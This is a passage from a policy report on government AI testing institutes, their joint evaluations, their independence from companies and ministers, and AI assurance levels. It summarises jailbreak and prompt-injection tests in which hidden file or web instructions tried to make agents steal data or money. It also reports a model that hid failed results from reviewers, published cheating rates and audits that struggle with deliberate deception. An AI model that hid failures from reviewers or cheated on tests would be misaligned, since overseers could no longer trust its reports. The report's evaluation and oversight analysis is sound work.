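| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models working as agents | 156 tasks per language | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, cyber security | Two unnamed open-source models | 119 hacking puzzles | — | Britain, the EU AI Office, Australia |

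The institutes cared more about the methods than the scores, and said so in each exercise. The exercises therefore help little in judging which model is safer, but they show unusually well how much a result depends on who runs the test.

### Three testers and one model

In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports scores of 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British team and, at first, 89.9% for the Singaporean team. The teams shared their code, read the records together and found that their programs had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how much it could write while reasoning. After they resolved these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

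The American and British teams had put their margins of error at 0.5 and 0.6 points, so a gap of more than six points would have looked like a real difference between models. They found the problem only because they compared results. An institute working alone with the same fault in its code might have published the lower figure without noticing the error.

On a reading test, the teams gave the model different amounts of help. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. None of the teams made a mistake. The British figure is more useful to a buyer who plans to use a model with little preparation, and the American figure is more useful to someone worried about a determined attacker.

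### Safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), describes the second exercise. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable.

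On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The gap was much wider for jailbreaking. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, while for the other model the figures were 33% and 23%. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

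Some scores are hard to interpret because the models knew some languages poorly. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Many of the Telugu answers that counted as harmless had nothing to do with the question. An incompetent model can therefore look safe, and its score could fall when a later version learns enough Telugu to give dangerous advice. The Canadian team, which annotated Telugu, suggested that the model's safest reply to most of these prompts would have been to say that it did not understand the language.

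Translation also changed what the test measured. A request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds more innocent. In Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016, a prompt about copying the poem no longer described an offence. Vij and colleagues conclude that evaluators should adapt prompts to each culture rather than only translate them. Adapted prompts would make each test more realistic but comparisons between languages less exact.

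The institutes also tested whether a second model could replace the human annotators. In six of the ten languages, the judging model disagreed with the annotators more than 5% of the time, with a high of 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. It also made simpler errors. One model, told in French not to reveal the password "Delta012", replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012". The judging model marked this as a successful defence, even though the reply contained the password.

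These disagreement rates make the judge look better than it was. Japan published a full breakdown for 800 answers, of which human annotators found 111 unacceptable. The judge accepted 59 of those 111, or 53%. Because it never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted, they disagreed about acceptability in only 7% of all cases. An evaluator who reports only the overall agreement rate could therefore hide the fact that a judge misses most failures. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

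### Agents and test settings

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the exercise used simulated tools, such as imitation email and banking services, so that no agent could do real harm. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. Other tasks were ambiguous, such as sending private information to a contact when two contacts had the same name.

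One model passed an average of 46% of tasks across the nine languages, and the other passed 23%. These rates are far below those of the chatbot exercise, but the models and tasks were different, and not every failure was dangerous. In English, for example, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. The institutes recommend reporting each type of task separately, which seems right because sending money to a thief is a different fault from being unable to open a file.

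The differences between languages are also uncertain. With 156 tasks and one run, a score of 46% could be off by about eight points either way by chance alone. The first model's scores ranged from 33% to 57%, too wide a spread for chance to explain fully, but most languages with adjacent scores are too close to rank. English came out ahead only for the stronger of the two models.

The judging models did worse than before. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified the request as harmless. This time the organisers kept the judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet, so some of the increase in disagreement may be because the annotators worked more independently.

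In the cyber strand, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. The choice of puzzles mattered most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's, probably because the other model had additional settings that limited the randomness. Testers who report the same temperature may therefore have run different tests if their other settings differed.

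Repeating the test also mattered, because one model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not on others. A tester who ran each puzzle once could have reported either success or failure for more than half the set. The uncertainty in the overall success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts per puzzle, probably because results varied more between puzzles than between attempts at the same puzzle.

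Doubling the computing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped either model, and most of the benefit had come before one million. Newer models keep improving far beyond that on AISI's cyber ranges, so this 2025 result would be a poor guide for setting budgets today.

### Who can repeat a test?

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from annotating Kiswahili answers to writing new tasks on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so a lack of money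 can't be the whole explanation, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would slow an exercise down, because one experienced team could run everything faster. But a country that cannot repeat a test has to take the result on trust, much as a buyer does with a developer's claims. Kenya also has the best chance of noticing when a grader misreads Kiswahili, but it had little control over the grader.

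The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. Since then the network, now called NAAIMES, has concentrated on workshops and written guidance. It completed its first best-practice document in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on CAISSI's guidelines and advises outside evaluators who run existing tests.

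Several of its recommendations address problems that the joint tests exposed. Evaluators should always score different models in the same way, but may vary the instructions to get each model's best performance. They should check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and record every change they make to improve a model's score. A new audit firm could use this advice straight away, and would probably avoid the mistake that lowered Singapore's score by six points.

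The document leaves out agents, red teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up most of AISI's work. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so a housing agency could commission a well-run test and still not know whether the score was good enough. The members plan to work on agents next, and they will need to move faster than they did with chatbots. The new guidance appeared 20 months after the pilot, and by then agents were already attacking real networks.

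## Are state evaluators independent of companies and of ministers?

Institutes can catch technical mistakes by repeating each other's tests, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did with their mathematics scores, but this doesn't help if a company persuades an institute to soften a finding or a minister stops the institute from publishing it. Independence has at least four parts, and an institute can have some without the others.

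| Independence of | How a company could interfere | How a minister could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Offer funding that the institute would miss | Cut the budget after an unwelcome report |
| Access | Withhold the next model | Tell companies to withhold it |
| Staff | Hold out the prospect of a better-paid job | Dismiss the head |
| Publication | Press for changes to a draft | Stop or delay the report |

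Taxpayers fund both AISI and CAISSI, so neither depends on companies for money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. This is true of most testing, but not of the two institutes' work. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, but that money pays for outside research, not AISI's tests.

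### The charge of capture

An industry has captured an agency when the agency serves the firms it should be checking. AISI and CAISI make no rules, but they might still favor a company by writing a lenient report. AISI wants to test each new model early and has no power to demand access, so it has a reason not to embarrass the developer, even if the developer never threatens to withhold access.

Joint research could strengthen state evaluators' ties to the companies they test. CAISI's agreements with developers cover research as well as testing. A tester who spends months working with a company's engineers learns where the model is weak, but may also come to share their view of which weaknesses matter.

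Staff move between the institutes and the AI laboratories in both directions. AISI recruits from the leading laboratories, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former head of the American institute, joined Anthropic to lead its "beneficial deployments", as Fortune (2026) reports. Few people outside the laboratories know how to test a frontier model, so a ban on hiring from them would leave governments with weaker testers. A waiting period for people who leave the institutes would do less harm to testing, and would address the greater risk that a tester goes easy on a company because they hope to work there next year.

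A company's right to comment on a draft is harder to judge. A developer that reads the draft can correct a wrong version number or spot a detail that would help an attacker, but it can also try to remove unflattering findings. The MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the exchange but doesn't name the evaluator. Some of the redactions may have protected real secrets, but an outsider can't tell which. It would help if evaluators kept the final say over their reports and marked every passage cut at a company's request.

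AISI's published record is the best evidence against the claim that companies have captured it. In 2026 it published cheating rates for named OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also published the finding on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, which was in tension with OpenAI's description of the model. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

AISI's results for that model also seem to have been unflattering. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI found GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. This account is second-hand, so the figure warrants some caution.

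Findings about a model's conduct are better evidence of independence than findings about its abilities. A report that a model broke through AISI's hardest cyber range is alarming, but it also advertises the model. A developer would not want customers to see a table showing how often its model cheats. AISI could have softened or dropped other reports without outsiders knowing, but its record makes it hard to believe that it simply tells developers what they want to hear.

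The American centre's recent record is more one-sided. In July 2026 it assessed two Chinese models and published the results. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The centre assessed the other model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, jointly with Britain. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

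The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This was a sensible way to compare capabilities, but it means the assessment doesn't show whether those safeguards would have done better. A centre that publishes the weaknesses of foreign products and keeps those of its domestic partners private can mislead buyers even when every figure is correct.

### White House direction of the American centre

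Evidence of pressure from government is much clearer than evidence of pressure from companies, at least in the United States. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI could continue testing and working with other agencies. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report.

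The security concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. It justifies withholding some details, but not all results. AISI regularly publishes scores while keeping its most dangerous tasks secret. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish as much research as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

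The centre was also losing its leaders. In April the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days as head. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction, according to the Daily Signal. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Past work at an AI company can be a fair reason to worry about capture, but if those people are right, the administration held it against Burns for political reasons.

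Chris Fall, who took over from Burns, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not done so by November, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was also running the centre.

In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to a Commerce official, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official said the move was planned because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's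 decisions on AI.

In an Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News, two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI, but said that the president would ensure continued American leadership in the technology.

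The centre still publishes some work, but the public has lost its regular reports on how particular models perform. The two assessments of Chinese models came after the June instruction, and on 24 November the centre released a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Officials had described the halt in regular reports as a pause while they implemented the executive order. Three months after a White House official called the new tests final, the Associated Press found that the reports had still not resumed.

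One argument for bringing CAISI closer to the White House is that an evaluator's work makes no difference if nobody consults it, however independent it is. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that CAISI had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence. CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CNN found little agreement within the administration about who was responsible for overseeing AI.

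However, the White House could read CAISI's results before making a decision without controlling what the public can read. Informal reporting may also leave no record of who asked for a report to change, whereas a formal transfer would at least show Congress who was in charge.

The centre's place within the Commerce Department creates another conflict. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes them as effectively a licensing regime. A developer that gives CAISSI a model without safeguards therefore shows the model's most dangerous abilities to the department that can restrict its sale. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes questions about whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced the restriction of Fable 5. The administration's allies deny that it did. Even if CAISSI's tests are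 sound, companies may worry that officials will use the results selectively.

### Changes of remit

A minister who wants to avoid awkward findings on a subject can leave it out of the institute's remit. This is easier than suppressing a report, because there is no report for anyone to miss.

When Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, said security had been its focus from the start. The change was smaller in practice than the new name suggested, since the institute later published large studies of political persuasion and emotional reliance.

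The American change went further. When Lutnick announced it in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to NIST, the centre now focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

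The centre also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, and works with NIST to ensure American dominance of international standards. These promotional duties fit badly with neutral measurement, because the centre must both test American products and promote them abroad. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and Congress split the commission up in 1974 partly for that reason.

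There are good arguments for a narrow remit. CAISSI can't study everything on $10 million a year, and a government has the clearest advantage over universities in work that needs classified knowledge. People also disagree politically about what is fair, for example in ranking housing applicants, and an institute that takes a side could lose the political support it needs for its work on weapons.

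The arguments against concern the harms and research that get left out. A housing tool that treats families differently because of their surnames harms them now, whether or not it threatens national security. Limiting research to "demonstrable" risks is also a poor rule, because researchers often can't demonstrate a risk until they have looked for it. Before July 2026, an official might have dismissed the idea of an AI agent pressing a stranger to accept malicious code. AISI had been studying related risks for years, which helped it investigate when an agent did this.

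A narrow remit doesn't guarantee protection for the subjects that remain, either. The administration told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complains in his letter that the centre's latest assessments leave this out.

A small institute can reasonably narrow its scope if the government assigns the subjects it drops to another body. Britain has not done this for discrimination. In the United States, NIST's ARIA programme covers some of these subjects, but only on a small scale.

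### The NSA's double role

The classified route under Executive Order 14409 is even harder for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standards and judges against them, which concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the relevant technical expertise can catch mistakes.

Such mistakes are easy to make, as Singapore's faulty mathematics score showed. A similar error by the NSA near its threshold could exempt a dangerous model from government review or subject a harmless one to it. Because the benchmark is secret, the developer might never be able to show what went wrong.

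The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are run by outside organisations under long-term government contracts. Its candidates include the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cyber security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the American scheme for approving cloud services.

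The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable because the centres already work for the Department of Defense. That relationship is also the proposal's main weakness, because the department would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of it. The assessors would be independent of developers but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

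Anthropic would have particular reason to object. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Centres sponsored by the Department of Energy might be a better choice, since that department also has secure laboratories and is not involved in the dispute. Still, the Federation's version would improve on the present arrangement, because a second technical team would at least see the work.

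### AISI's letter to the prime minister

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of Britain's AISI, warned that developers were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement, though the directors were very unsure how far this would go.

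Their main conclusion, which they called "highly uncertain", was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were more definite about current safety techniques. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that these have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Faisal reports a blunter passage, where they say that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend.

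The letter also used the companies' own figures. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The letter put that figure next to a warning that oversight may not keep up, which a developer trying to reassure customers and regulators would have been unlikely to do.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, and his office and AISI both published it that day. It is hard to imagine the same happening in the United States that month, when CAISI had no permanent head and its reports on models had stopped.

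But the letter is weaker evidence that AISI is independent of ministers than that it is independent of companies. It helped Burnham politically, because he used it to support the plan he had announced in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. AISI's August report on its own testing failures is better evidence, because AISI published it even though it embarrassed a government body. The hardest case would be a finding that contradicted a minister's policy, such as a warning about a model that the government was about to buy.

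One of Burnham's proposed principles for the G20 is that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Evaluators working there could see records that AISI rarely gets. But spending every day among the people they were checking could also lead to capture, so their employer would need to rotate them and protect their right to report problems.

### Which safeguards exist?

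| Safeguard | AISI | CAISSI | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own basis in statute | No | No, though a bill in the House covers the centre | South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for its institute |
| A legally fixed term for its head | No | No | — |
| A legal duty to publish test results | No | No | — |
| Scrutiny by legislators | Committee hearings and reports | Letters from members of both parties | The European Parliament can question the Commission about the AI Office |

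Scrutiny is the only one of the four safeguards that both institutes have, and the American case shows its limits. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the administration had removed the centre's leaders and blocked its reports, and why documents about its agreements with companies were no longer public. More than two months after the deadline, the centre still had no permanent head and the reports had not returned. Members of the minority party can't compel an answer to such questions. British committees can question officials in public, which makes interference more embarrassing, but they can't stop a minister from changing AISI's remit.

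A statute alone doesn't guarantee independence. South Korea's institute is still part of an organization that develops AI, and the European AI Office is part of the European Commission, so politicians ultimately direct it.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, has all four safeguards. It has its own Act of Parliament, its leading members serve fixed terms, it has to publish forecasts at least twice a year, and the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. The Treasury funds the office but has to accept forecasts it dislikes.

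AISI would need to be allowed to withhold dangerous information. Parliament could still require it to publish a short notice for every model it tests, giving the version, the dates, the general result, and the reasons for withholding anything else. If a notice did not appear on time, MPs would know to ask why.

A duty to publish reports by a deadline might also work better in the United States than a fixed term for CAISI's head. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, before the member's term had ended. A president could also pressure CAISI to ignore a publishing deadline, but people waiting for the report would notice.

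## Can public testing support assurance that others can rely on?

Even if AISI were completely independent and published every result on time, a hospital could not treat those results as a guarantee. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an assistant built on GPT-6.2 Astra, and its managers read that AISI tested the model in November 2026 and found that it can break into a well-defended simulated network when its safeguards are off. The managers can't tell from this result whether it is safe to connect the assistant to patient records, and AISI has made no promises to them.

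### From a test result to a reliable claim

The hospital needs a stated requirement, a competent assessor who is accountable for the work, a defined scope, an expiry date, and a remedy if the assessor is wrong. AISI's test provided only some of these.

| Element | AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold | A rule about the assistant, such as never showing one patient's records to another |
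| Assessor | Highly skilled, but accountable to ministers and Parliament | Someone who also answers to the hospital |
| Scope | One version, safeguards off, in a simulated company network | The assistant as installed, with its filters and its access to records |
| Expiry | No date | A date, and a list of changes that would end the claim sooner |
| Remedy | None | Correction, withdrawal or compensation |

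AISI has been open about these limits. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote in its approach to evaluations that it did not aim to designate any system "safe". It gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy, left release decisions to them, and described its role as a "secondary check". The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that the science was probably "too nascent" for independent tests to work as certification. NIST limits its ARIA programme in much the same way, and its *Real World Matters* rules out operational, reporting, oversight and certification uses. AISI's tests have improved a great deal since 2024, but that improvement does not amount to a warranty.

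AISI came closest to assurance when it said its findings supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models. OpenAI had stated a threshold, and AISI, as an outsider, checked the evidence against it. But the hospital needs someone to confirm that a system is safe enough, which is harder because failed attacks never completely rule out danger.

Other users need different evidence. An insurer wants to know how often a system will cause losses and how large they will be, but a success rate on a cyber range provides neither figure. A regulator may have to defend its evidence in court, which is difficult if the tester keeps its methods confidential, as AISI does. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means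 for buyers, not builders* says that AISI does not assess what a model will do in a particular organisation, so the buyer still has to check that.

Kim and colleagues show how an outside assessor could carry out that check. Their method includes a chart of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric of good practice, and a report template that draws on accounting. They tried it on the housing tool and a company's document-tagging tool, and discussed it with six experienced practitioners. They do not claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes, so an agency could use the method to find problems but should be cautious about treating a good score as proof that its tool is fair.

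### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be and how much the auditor has taken on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and some company documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
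| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As level 3, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

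At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor might also have repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. At both levels, auditors mainly catch honest mistakes. They need level 3 or 4 to detect most deliberate deception, and neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

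The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. For example, a developer might protect its public chatbot well but give a business customer a version with weaker safeguards, or secure its public interface but guard the model's weights poorly.

AISI's technical work reaches level 1 and sometimes goes further. It uses private tests, examines model versions with safeguards off, and has experts spend hours attacking the safeguards, all of which an auditor would do at level 1 or 2. AISI's *Early lessons* describes automated tests that take a few days and more intensive ones that take several weeks, so only the most intensive tests match the typical length of a level 1 audit. But even level 1 requires written statements from the company, a review of its documents, and interviews with key staff about how it is run.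 AISI seldom has access to company records, so even its best evaluations cover the technical part of a level 1 audit but little of the organisational part.

CAISI is harder to place because its agreements do not specify how long it tests each model or which records it sees. Its use of models with reduced safeguards suggests that its technical work is also around level 1. NIST's ARIA pilot did not examine companies, so it falls below level 1. However, ARIA tests what happens when ordinary people use a product, which counts for little under the levels. A housing agency might learn more from a small field test of its own tool than from a level 2 audit of the company that built the underlying model.

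### When a model changes after its test

A developer can replace the model behind a product with a much more capable one without changing anything the user sees. For example, a vendor that switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would replace a model that passed 52.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks on average with one that passed 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

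Suppose the vendor of the housing tool collects evidence for several claims in March. In June, the developer trains the underlying model further, adds web search, and relaxes a filter that was blocking too many harmless requests.

| Claim in March | Status in June | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed a given share of expert cyber tasks | Still true of the old version only | It records a past test |
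| An expert needs seven hours to bypass the safeguards | Lapsed | The developer has changed a filter |
| The model cannot finish a particular cyber range | Lapsed | Training or web search may have made the difference |
| Changing only the surname alters fewer than one ranking in a hundred | Suspended until someone repeats the test | The new version may treat names differently |
| Caseworkers correct most wrong rankings | Doubtful | The new version may make mistakes that are harder to notice |
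| The developer tests every version before release | Stands if it tested this one | It concerns the company's practice |

Claims that a model cannot do something are the least likely to remain true. For example, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier version had not.

The surname claim is easy to renew. If the true rate of changed rankings were 1%, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* pairs would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at 299 pairs. The vendor could therefore run about 300 new pairs automatically and, if no ranking changed, make the claim again with 95% confidence. If one ranking changed, it would need about 475 pairs. The claim about caseworkers is much harder to renew because someone has to watch people use the new version. It may also matter more to applicants, since caseworkers are their main protection when the tool is wrong.

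Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If a condition changes significantly, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. The proposal includes checking slow-moving things, such as how a company is governed, once or twice a year, and monitoring a model's behaviour continuously. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as significant. AISI's list of reasons to test again includes new tools, longer inputs and extra training, but also outside events, such as the release of better agent software, so a claim can expire even if the developer has not changed the model.

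The buyer also has to find out when the model has changed. Brundage and colleagues report that when providers' systems are overloaded, they sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed model without telling evaluators. At level 2, auditors would record a statistical "fingerprint" of the model they tested and compare it with the model in use. A housing agency can't easily do this, so its contract should at least require the vendor to announce every change of model.

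### Shared tools and a government chemistry test

A public body can help private assessors without doing every assessment itself. AISI already gives away Inspect, its testing software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard, which would reduce costs for new firms. The risk is that assessors using the same software would all make the same mistakes. If the British, American and Singaporean testers had all used the same faulty code in their joint mathematics test, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to look for an error.

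Governments can also supply reference tests, which let different assessors measure models in the same way. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, an American company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Experts chose its 600 chemistry questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a synthesis, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

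Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered a question even when they had identified that it could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

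DualChem has 600 questions, so a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to separate strong models from weak ones reasonably well. But Scale and CAISSI have not set a pass mark, and Scale leaves policy decisions to the government. The benchmark also measures uplift only indirectly, because it tests what a model knows and involves no novices.

The partnership used each side's strengths sensibly. The government chose chemistry, and Scale knew how to build a large test. The questions are also private. But the first benchmark appeared 20 months after the partnership began. Scale also has an obvious conflict of interest because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* says developers will be able to test a model once through Scale and share the results with several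 countries' institutes. This would save work, but CAISI should make sure Scale's competitors can use the same tests, or one company could control access to a public standard.

### Britain's roadmap and its £11 million fund

Britain wants private firms to do most of this work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British assurance market, which employs about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It predicts that this contribution will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Outside assessors make up a small part of the market, and buyers struggle to judge their quality. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

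Officials considered three ways to give buyers a mark of quality: certifying individual assessors, certifying methods such as a bias audit, or accrediting whole firms. They chose to start with individuals. Standards for AI assurance are still developing, and an official certificate for one method might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification is also slow. The Common Criteria, a widely used cybersecurity scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and a frontier model might have several successors by then. The government left certification of AI products out of the plan.

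Starting with individual assessors makes sense while methods are changing quickly, because a well-trained assessor can learn a new test. But a qualified assessor can still use a poor test, so their qualifications alone will not protect the hospital. Training is also at an early stage. Research for the government found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because existing courses are expensive or have little practical use.

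In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to build the AI assurance profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium will spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, defining the skills assessors need, and listing the information clients should give them. A certification scheme would follow, probably beginning with auditors. A hospital is therefore unlikely to be able to hire an AI auditor certified under the scheme before the second half of 2027.

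UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The housing tool's vendor could earn such a certificate by showing that it has a sound process for finding and correcting bias, but the certificate would not show that the tool passes the surname test.

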